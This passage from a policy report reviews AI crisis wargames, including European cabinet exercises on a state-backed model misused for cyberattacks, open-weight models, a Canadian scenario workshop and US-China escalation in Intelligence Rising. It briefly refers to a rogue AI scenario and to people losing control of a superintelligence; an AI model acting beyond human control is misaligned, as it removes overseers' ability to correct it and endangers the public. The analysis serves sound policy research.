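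The two governments have since moved towards something similar. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). As of 17 November, they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

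Players asked for the channel once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible, but it might be even more useful in the first turn, when China is still a suspect. Evidence from China would help the president more than a denial, which a guilty government would also give. Suppose the president thinks there is a 50% chance that China is responsible. Suppose also that an innocent China would share detailed records of attacks on its own systems 60% of the time, and a guilty one would produce convincing fakes 10% of the time. If the records arrive, the chance that China is guilty falls to about 14%. If they don't, it rises to about 69%, which is still below the 75% needed to justify mobilising in the earlier example. For the exchange to work within a week, officials on both sides would need to have agreed beforehand what records to send and who would check them.

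## Governments with little control over the model

The American advisers in RAND's exercises find advanced AI hard to judge and even harder to contain, but most of the companies they would need to contact are in their own country. Other governments may face a developer that is abroad and has no obligations to them, or one at home that is too important to punish. They may also face a model that nobody, including its developer, can withdraw. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Canada have worked through such problems. RAND has also run games on what companies and civil society could do if governments fell short.

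### When the state has backed the developer

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials had to deal with an AI model that their own government had paid for. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They ran one each with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each exercise used RAND's two-turn format, with 15 to 20 officials acting as cabinet members.

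The designers based the exercises on the International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel includes people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Stephen Clare worked on both projects. The exercises therefore make officials think through the report's concerns but don't independently confirm them.

In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional model, FlowGPT, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer as a national champion. The company's dependence on public money gives the government influence over it, but players found that using that influence against the developer would mean admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic damage of turning on a strategic asset.

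The cabinet also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks itself, so it depended on the assessments that the developer chose to provide. FlowGPT's developer has a reason to play down what its model can do, because it could lose customers and government support if it described the danger honestly. The company in Two Moonshots, by contrast, might exaggerate. Government testers of FlowGPT would therefore have to look for understated capabilities rather than exaggerated ones.

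Players suggested using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. This would work best before a crisis. A company applying for a grant will probably agree if the government asks it to report serious misuse within a day and give official testers access to the model. Once attacks have started, the government's main threat is to withdraw the money, which could damage a company it has spent years building up.

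A government that hasn't funded the developer can't use this approach, and legal powers may not make up for that. A regulator can keep a foreign product off the market, but it will have more trouble making a foreign company show it an unreleased model. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, a commentary on access to a model from the American developer Anthropic, points out that Europe has legal authority but no body that companies and security agencies trust to test sensitive models. Britain built such a body and signed an agreement with the United States in 2024 to share testing methods and exchange staff.

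### What the second turn takes away

In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and people with enough computing power can run their own copies, remove any safeguards, and keep using the model even if the developer later withdraws it.

Shamir and colleagues report that this eliminates the leverage the cabinet had in the first turn. The table shows why, assuming that only the developer can run FlowGPT.

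| Measure | FlowGPT | The open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Close criminals' accounts | The developer can do this quickly | Criminals with their own copies don't need accounts |
| Strengthen the safeguards | One update reaches every user | Old copies keep working, and users can undo the changes |
| Collect records of misuse | The developer may have them | Nobody has a complete record |
| Withdraw the model | Possible, at a high political price | Copies stay in use |
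| Use public funding as leverage | Possible, because the developer relies on it | Of little use once the weights are public |
| Protect hospitals, power grids and other targets | Useful | Equally useful |

The new model also makes some first-turn decisions look worse. Suppose criminals use FlowGPT in 1,000 attacks a month, and the cabinet shuts it down. If they can still carry out 900 of those attacks with the rival model, the shutdown prevents only 100 a month, and every law-abiding customer still loses the service. The cabinet would face the full political backlash for a fairly small benefit. The shutdown might still gain a few weeks before the criminals switched, which would be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time to repair their systems.

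Players' ideas for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on important systems. Only the simulations would help much against both models, because they find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit with any software. A government unsure how long it will keep its influence over a developer should probably start with simulations.

A government's influence over a closed model may not last long. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes open models consistently catching up with the most advanced ones within months. If open models take six months to catch up and a cabinet takes four months to agree on restrictions, the restrictions will be fully effective for about two months.

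The institute still considers this pattern good for most countries. It argues that no state except the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every part of the AI supply chain, so the others have to choose which forms of dependence they can manage. A developer can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. This leaves the cabinet helpless against criminals in the second turn, but it would also protect the cabinet from a foreign supplier that wanted to cut it off.

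Open weights therefore offer European governments benefits as well as risks. In *When AI Agents Attack* (2026), Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to depend less on the most advanced American models, monitor AI cyberattacks in real time, and invest in AI defences. Strict limits on open-weight models might reduce criminal misuse but increase that dependence. A more targeted policy would ask for testing of unusually capable models before developers publish the weights, since the weights can't be recalled afterwards.

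### Deciding whether it is a crisis

Players in the European sessions debated whether they faced a national crisis or a more routine operational problem. The question is reasonable because cyberattacks happen every day, and FlowGPT made them faster and more frequent without an obvious turning point. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, 26 people have already died when the discussion starts.

The cabinet also had a conflict of interest. Declaring a crisis would draw attention to the model it had funded, so ministers might prefer to call the attacks routine for a little longer. Players wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. One advantage is that officials would choose them before knowing whose reputation was at stake.

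Setting a good threshold is difficult. Suppose a country normally averages ten serious attacks on hospitals a month, and the attacks are independent of each other. The table shows how two possible thresholds would perform at that average and if AI doubled it to 20.

| Declare a crisis at | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of noticing in the first month after attacks double |
|---|---|---|
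| 16 attacks | About 5% | About 84% |
| 20 attacks | About 0.4% | About 53% |

A threshold of 16 attacks would produce a false alarm about once every 20 months. A threshold of 20 would produce one only about every 24 years, but it would miss the change in the first month nearly half the time. Real attacks often come in waves, so false alarms would be more common than this. A sensible compromise is to use both thresholds, calling an urgent meeting at 16 attacks and taking emergency measures at 20.

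These responses depend on knowing what level of AI misuse is normal. Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the most important gap for governments is the lack of evidence on how attackers actually misuse AI. For most purposes, it says, governments can now assume that attackers use AI, and should ask how much capability it adds and what effects it has. Most work over the past three years has instead assessed what models could do, often before their release.

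This suggests that governments should decide whether to declare a crisis based on damage, such as the number of hospitals that have had to turn patients away. Proving that AI made the difference could take investigators weeks, and the hospitals need help in the meantime. Officials could decide separately whether to restrict a particular model. They do need to know AI's contribution before doing that, because criminals might have managed most of the attacks without it.

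Players ran into a related problem when deciding where to send help. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the cabinet couldn't tell which ones to protect first. Players thought that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a broad public warning or silence. For example, telling hospitals which program to update tonight is more helpful and less frightening than telling the whole country to be careful. But officials can only give such advice if they know which hospitals use the program.

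### Getting help from other governments

No European government could manage the open-weight model alone, because criminals could run it anywhere. Players agreed that they needed international cooperation but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. They wanted multilateral arrangements that governments could activate quickly, which in practice means settling most of the details beforehand.

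They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Wider sharing would help more countries defend themselves, and criminals with a free model may attack Russian or Chinese companies as readily as French ones. But it could reveal how a government discovered the attacks and which of its systems were vulnerable. A government could get some of the benefits of both approaches by publishing the technical signs of an attack and telling only its allies how it found them.

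Some players saw the crisis as an opportunity because it brought attention, money and political will that they could use for lasting improvements. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) similarly argues that rapid progress on international agreements may only become possible once inaction hurts governments and companies too much to ignore. It cites the Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreement on international nuclear safety norms.

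Chernobyl did lead to an agreement, so it can't show how often disasters do. The players' complaint about slow negotiations is also a reason not to wait for a disaster. A crisis might persuade governments to sign an agreement within weeks if diplomats have already written it. If diplomats have to start drafting during the crisis, the political will may disappear before they finish, and the attacks will continue in the meantime.

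### Restricting models or pursuing attackers

A government that can't control a model could focus on the people who might misuse it. In RAND's Viral Uplift exercises, players including senior officials, analysts and specialists responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues found that the players' advice depended partly on whether they thought it more fruitful to restrict AI models or to focus on specific threat actors.

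Restricting models might mean requiring developers to check who their users are or to withhold certain capabilities. This could stop attackers whom no intelligence agency has heard of. It could also slow medical researchers and cost companies money, and players recognised a tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. Pursuing particular actors leaves legitimate research alone but misses any group the government doesn't know about.

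Suppose 20 groups want to misuse AI. Intelligence agencies know about 15 of them and can stop 12, which leaves eight. If model restrictions would stop half of those eight, four remain. But if an equally capable open-weight model without restrictions is available, the restrictions may stop nobody, leaving all eight. Restrictions are therefore most valuable when they cover every model capable enough for the misuse, which a government with influence over only one developer can't arrange.

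According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report by Shenk and colleagues, the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and players consistently preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and better detection of threats. European players faced with the open-weight model had reason to reach a similar conclusion, although their crisis was different.

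The players also saw where to set the thresholds for deterrence and escalation as a key issue. A government has to decide whether to threaten punishment when a state starts seeking such a weapon, once it has one, or only if it uses one. An early threshold could prevent more harm, but the government would have to act on weaker evidence and possibly against several countries at once. A late threshold is easier to justify, but a hostile state may learn from it exactly how far it can go.

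Whether a threat works also depends on how likely the target thinks it is to be caught. If a state thinks there is a 20% chance that others will discover its programme, the punishment has to be more than five times as large as the programme's value to deter it. At 50%, the punishment only has to be more than twice as large. This helps to explain why players wanted better intelligence and a way to monitor the spread of these capabilities. Some terrorist groups may not care about punishment at all, so a government would have to stop them in other ways.

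The players' top priority was biological surveillance and early warning, which are useful whether the danger comes from a state or a small group, and whether the model is closed or open. They would also help after an accident like the one in the scenario, which a threat to punish deliberate attacks could not have prevented. But the scenario may partly explain the players' choice, because people who have just heard that a pandemic has begun are likely to wish they had known sooner. A scenario that started with a stolen AI model might have led them to choose differently.

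### A Canadian workshop without roles

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted the meeting with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the discussions.

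The Canadian exercise was a scenario workshop in which participants spoke as themselves. The organisers described a world in 2030, and participants discussed its risks and suggested policies. They didn't have to agree on a decision, and no facilitator told them what happened next. Players in the European exercises couldn't change what happened in the second turn either, but they played cabinet members and had to consider how their choices could hurt them politically. The Canadian workshop is therefore better evidence of what worried participants than of how they would behave under pressure.

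The organisers combined five possible speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gave 30 scenarios. They chose five, ranging from stalled progress to people losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. They favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them.

Their main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That is a good argument for planning, but the workshop adds little support for any particular probability because the organisers chose what people would discuss.

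*What Security Benefits or Risks Should the Government of Canada Consider*, from the Network for Strategic Analysis, cites the workshop and addresses the objection that Canada will not build AGI. Three of the four dangers it discusses, including catastrophic misuse, could arise before AI reaches human level, and none of them requires the AI to be Canadian.

The discussion of a superintelligence belonging to a single country showed most clearly how little control participants thought Canada would have. Some called a Chinese superintelligence the worst thing that could happen, and nobody identified a benefit. Participants were less afraid of an American one because the United States was an ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some suggested hoping to be on the Americans' good side. That is a poor plan, and a role-play could have tested it by having the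 American player refuse Canada access to the system.

The participants identified several steps that a country in Canada's position could take. It could create an office responsible for advanced AI, decide which foreign software its institutions may use, and collect reports of AI incidents as aviation authorities do for near misses. It could also designate some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure so that they could share information about national security risks. That would help with laboratories in Canada, but foreign ones would still have to volunteer the information.

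Other proposals needed cooperation between countries. Participants wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, with concrete measurements and agreed responses when AI passed certain levels. One said governments needed as much warning as possible to have time to respond. If the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that other governments lay the foundations of agreements those powers could join later. This is one of the few ways a country without a leading developer can influence the rules, though it depends on the leading powers eventually wanting such rules.

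The workshop also complicates the case against open-weight models. One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people controlled superintelligence. Others worried about cheap, widely available AI helping individuals carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Wider access makes it harder for one government or company to dominate everyone else, but it also helps criminals. Which effect matters more probably depends on how capable the model is, so a single policy for all open-weight models would be hard to defend.

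### What companies and civil society could do

When a government has little influence over a developer, the developer's customers, insurers and suppliers may have more. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what business and civil society could do where government action falls short. It draws on published research, interviews and observations from five RAND tabletop exercises. All three sources suggested that these groups were well placed to help, because much of the development and use of AI happens outside the state's direct control.

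Companies that build, host or use AI have the most direct options. Large developers, cloud providers and businesses that use AI for high-risk work could each have a team responsible for AI risk, a formal way to pass warnings to senior managers, and a written case for why their system is safe. Smaller businesses could start by making one executive responsible, listing where they use AI, identifying the riskiest uses, and making sure a person can override the system when necessary.

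Cloud providers could be especially important for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw a downloaded copy. Someone who wants to run thousands of copies may still need to rent computers, and a provider that notices large-scale attacks coming from its machines can close the account. This won't stop criminals who own enough hardware or use a careless provider, but it restores a little of the control that the European cabinets lost in their second turn.

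Major purchasers, investors and insurers could also reward safer developers. For example, a company that pays €2 million a year for insurance would save €500,000 if its insurer offered a 25% discount for independent safety testing. The company would then have a financial reason to pay for any test that costs less than that, even if no law required it. Because this incentive works on businesses that need insurance, customers or investment, and criminals need none of these, it could make ordinary use of AI safer without doing much about deliberate attacks.

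Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies could help people through the disruption by retraining workers, planning for job changes, strengthening local communities and providing credible information about AI. Trust would matter in the economic crises that Sytsma describes, where players were preparing for a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. A union or a local charity might persuade people who no longer believe the government or the AI companies.

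Cibralic and colleagues considered only actions feasible under existing laws and market conditions, so a government could encourage them without waiting for new legislation or a foreign developer's permission. The actions are voluntary, however, and a company that spends heavily on safety may lose business to one that doesn't. Common standards in procurement and insurance would reduce that disadvantage if enough large buyers adopted them.

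*OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that leading AI labs have also been running war games of this kind, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. A company could use such a game to work out how to warn the public quickly, or how to protect its reputation. A government that depends on the company for information would want its own officials to attend, so that they could learn in advance what the company planned to tell them in a disaster.

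## How rivalry between states escalates

The European cabinets and the Ottawa workshop had to plan for AI that other people controlled. The United States and China have leading developers of their own, and in many exercises each country's biggest problem is the other. Typically in Intelligence Rising, teams steal research, companies join national blocs, and somebody steals the most advanced model. The bloc in second place may then attack to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Last-minute talks usually fail, and someone often breaks any agreement they produce.

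Gruetzemacher and colleagues report these steps as recurring trends, so a particular game may not include all of them. Each step makes sense for the player who takes it, but together they are bad for everyone.

### Stealing instead of inventing

Early in a game, teams use cyber power mainly to steal or sabotage research. A theft uses one of a government's two policy actions for the turn, whereas the research may have taken a company several turns and most of its talent. Companies spy too, but less often than governments. Some states also use older methods: in one example from the study, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals at Western AI companies to reveal secret projects.

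Secret research makes spying more valuable, because a team whose rivals hide their work could lose without ever knowing it was behind. The rivals have a good reason to hide it, since a visible project attracts thieves. The facilitators found that a team's chance of winning through secret research often depended on hacking or on keeping hackers out. In one of their examples, the American government and Microsoft jointly attack a secret Tencent project to deploy radically transformative AI.

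In most games, players secretly used underhanded tactics that they publicly condemned in others. This does them little harm in the first few turns, but it probably hurts them later, when the same teams need to believe each other's promises.

### Companies take sides

Players on the American government team spend much of the early game trying to persuade American companies to join them, while the Chinese government and its company usually work together from the start. The company gets help against hackers, and the government gets research capacity it lacks.

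A company's lead then becomes a national lead, which gives the rival government a reason to respond with every means a state has. In most games, the two governments race by funding their companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority, the governments race each other directly, which often requires them to nationalise the companies because the companies are better at research than the governments are.

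Governments can't reliably avoid escalation by staying out of AI development. When neither the American nor the Chinese government does much, American companies tend to pull ahead and often neglect safety, and China sometimes responds with violence. A Chinese attack is more likely when two American companies are racing each other and cutting corners, because the Chinese team then faces a system that could be dangerous if it fails and could give America a huge advantage if it works. An American president who had left the companies alone could therefore end up in a conflict because of their decisions.

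### When the better hackers have the weaker model

The facilitators say it is surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research late in the game while the other leads in cyber power. This may be partly because the bloc that is behind in research has more to gain from hacking. It can steal the leader's model weights, data and algorithms instead of catching up through its own research.

The leading bloc sometimes anticipates this and uses an action to combine its members' cyber power in defence. The attack can still succeed, because dice decide the outcome and the defender has to stop every attempt. If the defence has a two-in-three chance of stopping each attempt, a rival that tries once a turn for three turns has about a 70% chance of getting in at least once.

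When one bloc steals another's model, both blocs have it. If this happens as the facilitator resolves the final turn, the teams have only minutes to react. Some attack or negotiate. In other games nobody acts, and both blocs deploy the model and roll separately for safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that late cyber operations make a bad outcome for the world more likely, and that anyone pursuing radically transformative AI alone should expect them.

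### Why the runner-up attacks

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks the leader to stop it from deploying. For example, China and Tencent learn from published research or from spies that Alphabet is close. They launch a cyber operation to halt the work or, if they get far enough, to steal the technology. American blocs have done the same when behind.

An attack can look sensible to a government that expects to lose everything by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that the runner-up assigns a value of 1 to a safe world that it leads and 0 to an unsafe world. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the leader. If it succeeds, the race resumes and the runner-up's prospects are worth 0.5. If it fails, the leader deploys anyway. The table shows what the attack is worth to the runner-up, not counting the losses from any war.

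| Chance that the leader's system is safe | Value to the runner-up of a safe world the leader controls | Expected gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 |

A runner-up that expects the leader to dominate it would fight a fairly destructive war to stop the leader's AI system, even if the system is probably safe. If it trusted the leader to let it run its own affairs, it would gain almost nothing by attacking. But this trust does much less to discourage an attack when the runner-up thinks the system may be unsafe. To avoid an attack, the leader therefore has to convince the runner-up that it won't try to dominate it and that its system is safe.

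The calculation probably makes attacking look better than it is, because it assumes that the race resumes without serious damage. The facilitators found that military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, deprived both sides of researchers and safety work, and gave everyone a strong incentive to deploy AI in the confusion. In a few games, players eventually used nuclear weapons.

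How often players attack is a poor guide to how often real leaders would. War on the Rocks warns that wargames give players a strong, unrealistic bias towards action. Players have no real cities to lose, and on the last turn they don't have to worry about what happens next. Their incentive to attack is still informative, because a real government that expected permanent defeat would have it too.

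### Hidden weapons and visible ones

Any large gap between the blocs in military or cyber strength made games less stable. The rules encourage this because a big enough lead in one score wins the game. That rule applies equally to hard power and cyber power, but the facilitators observed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising.

They suggest two reasons. First, teams have to build armed forces in public, which lets rivals respond by arming themselves or proposing a deal, but they can build cyber power secretly, so a rival may find out only when somebody has taken its model. Second, players seemed to think hacking broke fewer norms than using troops, which made it easier to order.

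The second reason makes the comparison a little unfair. Players used cyber power throughout the game but mostly kept their armies at home until the end, and an unused army will look stabilising. Hard power also isn't always visible. American companies in the game often object to working on autonomous weapons, but many times they secretly do the research in return for government favours.

The timing of an attack also matters. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that people should ask how cyber capabilities cause escalation under particular geopolitical conditions, from relative peace to impending war, rather than whether they cause it. Intelligence Rising fits this view quite well. Teams hacked each other widely in the early turns, and hard power usually played no major part until the endgame. In the final turn, the same kind of theft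 could start a war because the victim had no time left to recover its lead in any other way.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

When hard power matters before the endgame, it usually involves Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. A Chinese team that is behind in research can blockade Taiwan, or otherwise disrupt its chip exports, and slow the American companies without attacking the United States. The facilitators describe such moves as important but not decisive. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and they made the world less stable.

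A blockade stops new chips from arriving but leaves the ones already in data centres running. Researchers can also keep improving their algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of all AI progress. If the other half stopped, a company a year from its goal would need roughly two years. The delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to test new ideas, or shorter, because a company could move chips from serving customers to research.

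The blockading team therefore gains perhaps a year, which is half a turn. It may lose some of that if its own companies need the same chips. But it has also placed warships around an island its rival depends on, which gives that rival a strong reason to break the blockade. The delay helps only a government with a plan for the extra time, such as negotiating a treaty, and a blockade makes negotiating harder.

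On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played a wargame about a Taiwan crisis in which AI was a tool for attacking American transport, with no sudden jump in capability. *Red Kraken* describes the game, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran. A bipartisan group played the US government in the summer of 2027, as China effectively quarantined Taiwan. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the software that plans shipments, and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the agent disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days, then added attacks on the companies that run military logistics,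 and finally corrupted the data in undefended AI planning software. The attacks were meant to delay American forces while leaving the US government unsure whether a war had begun. CSIS considers the agent very effective at mimicking the Chinese government, but a single game without Chinese officials can't establish that.

### Agreements that somebody breaks

As deployment approaches, the American and Chinese governments often start to negotiate, especially when players portray their leaders realistically. They usually run out of time before finding terms both can accept. Even when they sign an agreement, a team often breaks it, and the game ends in cyberattacks or fighting.

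Facilitators can use an optional rule called the defection check. After the United States and China agree on a treaty and the companies support it, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. The facilitator also indicates how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the teams put into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheats.

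Whether a team cheats on a treaty depends on how likely the others are to catch it. Let d be the chance of getting caught, G the gain from cheating successfully and L the loss from getting caught. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − d)G is greater than dL, which means d is less than G/(G + L). If the gain is three times the loss, inspectors need a better than 75% chance of detecting a breach to deter cheating. Near the end of a game, the gain is larger because victory is close, and the loss is smaller because there is less time to impose a penalty. If the gain rises to nine times the loss, inspectors need a better than 90% chance. A treaty that deterred cheating in the second turn may therefore fail in the fifth, even if the inspections are just as good.

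A team may also cheat out of fear. If it can't tell whether its rivals are complying, it could lose to one that isn't by keeping its own promise. Better verification also helps with this, because it lets a team prove that it is complying.

A treaty with more parties is more likely to be broken. If four teams each keep a treaty 84% of the time, independently, all four will keep it only about half the time. If only two teams have enough research capacity for their cheating to matter, the treaty holds equally often when each keeps it about 71% of the time. The finding that at least one party usually cheats is therefore compatible with players being mostly honest.

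One breach is enough to undo the agreement because everyone else has slowed down, which lets the cheating team take the lead. That team also has a reason to skip any safety test that might reveal what it is doing. The others have lost time without making the world safer. If they find out, they have to restart their own work in a hurry or attack. Otherwise, they may not learn about the system until it is already running.

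A government can also sign a treaty in good faith and still breach it because one of its companies breaks the terms. In one of the facilitators' examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, then secretly advances them. In the games, American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Strict audits of the companies might catch this, but players rarely made them a priority.

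The evidence about treaties comes from only a few games, and these don't test whether verification works, because the facilitators assume it does when they tell players how easy cheating would be. Asking every team whether it wants to cheat may also give some players the idea, though they are free to say no. Players in other games kept to a pause, so broken agreements aren't inevitable.

### When America is in second place

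In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, part of its "Day After AGI" series, China suddenly has an AI for cyber operations that is better than America's, a reversal of the usual positions. After six runs, RAND reported in March 2026 that players favoured acquiring the Chinese system or disrupting it.

The players turned to theft and sabotage when their own country was behind, as runners-up do in Intelligence Rising. This is useful evidence because a different organisation designed the scenario and the players didn't have to guess how Chinese leaders think. An American government that would consider these moves should expect a Chinese government in second place to consider them too.

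The two options also conflict, because spies who want to copy a system need to stay unnoticed inside the network, and sabotage would reveal them. Both require hacking the country that has just become better at hacking, so either is more likely to fail than it would be against almost any other target. If an attempt failed, Beijing would learn how worried Washington was and have a reason to retaliate.

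RAND's Breakwater (April 2026) is a two-player game in which players decide whether to strike or hold back. A live opponent matters because the value of a strike depends on how the other player responds.

RAND has also studied the choice mathematically in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which starts from the prisoner's dilemma. In this standard model, each of two sides does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In RAND's version, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. The payoffs below are invented to show the structure, with America's first in each pair.

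| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| America cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| America sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In RAND's model, America gets 4 points instead of 3 by sabotaging a cooperative China, and 2 instead of 1 by sabotaging a hostile one. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Adding possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition fiercer. Repeated play also makes it worse, although in many simpler models repetition helps because each side can punish the other later.

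The final version of the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI, and these can make cooperation possible. In the invented example, suppose each country's sabotage reduces both countries' payoffs by r, perhaps because it leads to rushed and poorly tested systems. If China cooperates, America gets 4 − r from sabotage and 3 from cooperating. If China is hostile, America gets 2 − 2r from sabotage and 1 − r from cooperating. Cooperating is better in both cases if r is greater than 1. The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about nearly the same question, as some feared China more and others feared the AI more.

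### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

Some strategists want to use the threat of an attack by the runner-up as a deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying the data centre. Governments that know such a bid will fail should not attempt one. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating nuclear response.

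WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reported in September that an American expert had suggested actual military attacks targeting data centres to prevent a Chinese breakthrough in superintelligence.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a proposal for RAND's AGI centre, Mazarr argues that rival countries can't credibly threaten to attack each other's AI projects. Neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A threatened country might also race to build superintelligence before the attack came, hoping that the new system would protect it. With each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough, a misunderstanding could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

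Intelligence Rising games give the critics some support. Leading teams had good reason to expect an attack, and many raced anyway. But nobody in those games had announced a clear policy of sabotage, so the games didn't directly test such a policy. Attacks are also easier to time in the game than in reality, because everyone can see on the technology tree which advance comes last.

The disagreement depends heavily on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, with AI becoming superhuman in some fields much earlier than in others and many of the benefits taking years to appear. No single moment would then let one country dominate the other, and a preventive war would make little sense. If the AI Futures Project is right about an intelligence explosion, a government could reasonably fear permanent defeat for a period of months. Leaders' belief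 in a sudden arrival would be enough to make the situation dangerous, whether or not that belief was correct.

### Making an attack less tempting

The best outcomes in Intelligence Rising come from players who recognise the size of the problem early, build trust over years and eventually sign treaties with strict verification. These treaties have to cover companies as well as states. Each turn covers two years, so if trust takes four years to build, players have to start by the second or third turn of a typical game. By the time a team is ready to deploy advanced AI, its rivals have had years to decide whether to believe what the team says.

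Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that the other didn't expect to lose its independence. In the earlier table, this would raise the value a state places on its rival's victory from 0.2 to 0.5. Mazarr accepts that promises won't be enough between governments that trust each other so little, but they would be a starting point for other measures, such as working together to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The back channel to Beijing that players wanted in Robot Insurgency could also help with these measures.

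The proposal centres on resilience, which doesn't require trust. A country can spread out its data centres, protect them and keep spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. If these defences cut an attack's chance of success from 50% to 10%, the gain in the first row of the earlier table would fall from 0.160 to 0.032. Mazarr compares this with the real source of stability in the Cold War, which was that both sides could retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by launching one.

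Some of these measures conflict. Mazarr also recommends hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, but inspectors can't verify a treaty if they don't know where the data centres are. A government that wanted both protection and a verifiable treaty could declare all its sites and rely on strong walls, spare capacity and good network security instead of concealment. Its programme would be easier to attack than a hidden one, but rivals would find it much easier to trust.

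### The case against holding back

Many people think restraint is the greater risk because if one country slows down, that "could hand the other a decisive edge", as a RAND newsletter puts it. This is more worrying when the lead is small. Defense One (2026) quoted McCaul, a member of Congress involved in the Red Kraken exercise, as saying that China was three to five months behind. If America had a four-month lead and paused for six months while China carried on, it would end up two months behind. The players in Two Moonshots who most wanted to move fast reasoned similarly.

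Sarah Kreps argues that speeding up AGI development could make the world more stable. In a collection of papers that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, she says that much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Governments are more likely to miscalculate during that period, so reaching AGI sooner would shorten the danger. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues instead that unbridled competition invites disaster.

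Kreps is right that uncertainty is dangerous. It led players in Robot Insurgency to favour more aggressive responses, and it makes secret research alarming in Intelligence Rising. But the worst attacks in Intelligence Rising tend to come when the runner-up knows that the leader is close to winning. Reducing uncertainty therefore helps prevent mistaken attacks but doesn't remove the incentive for deliberate ones. Moving faster also leaves less time for verification, which would reduce uncertainty without a race.

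The argument about losing the lead is stronger against a pause by one country than against an agreement that both countries can check. Even Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. But a small lead gives a government little time to find out whether its rival is cheating. If the lead is four months, inspectors who need six months to discover a breach are too slow, and a president has a good reason not to sign. If they could discover it in one month, the United States would still be three months ahead when it found out.

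## How far the results can be trusted

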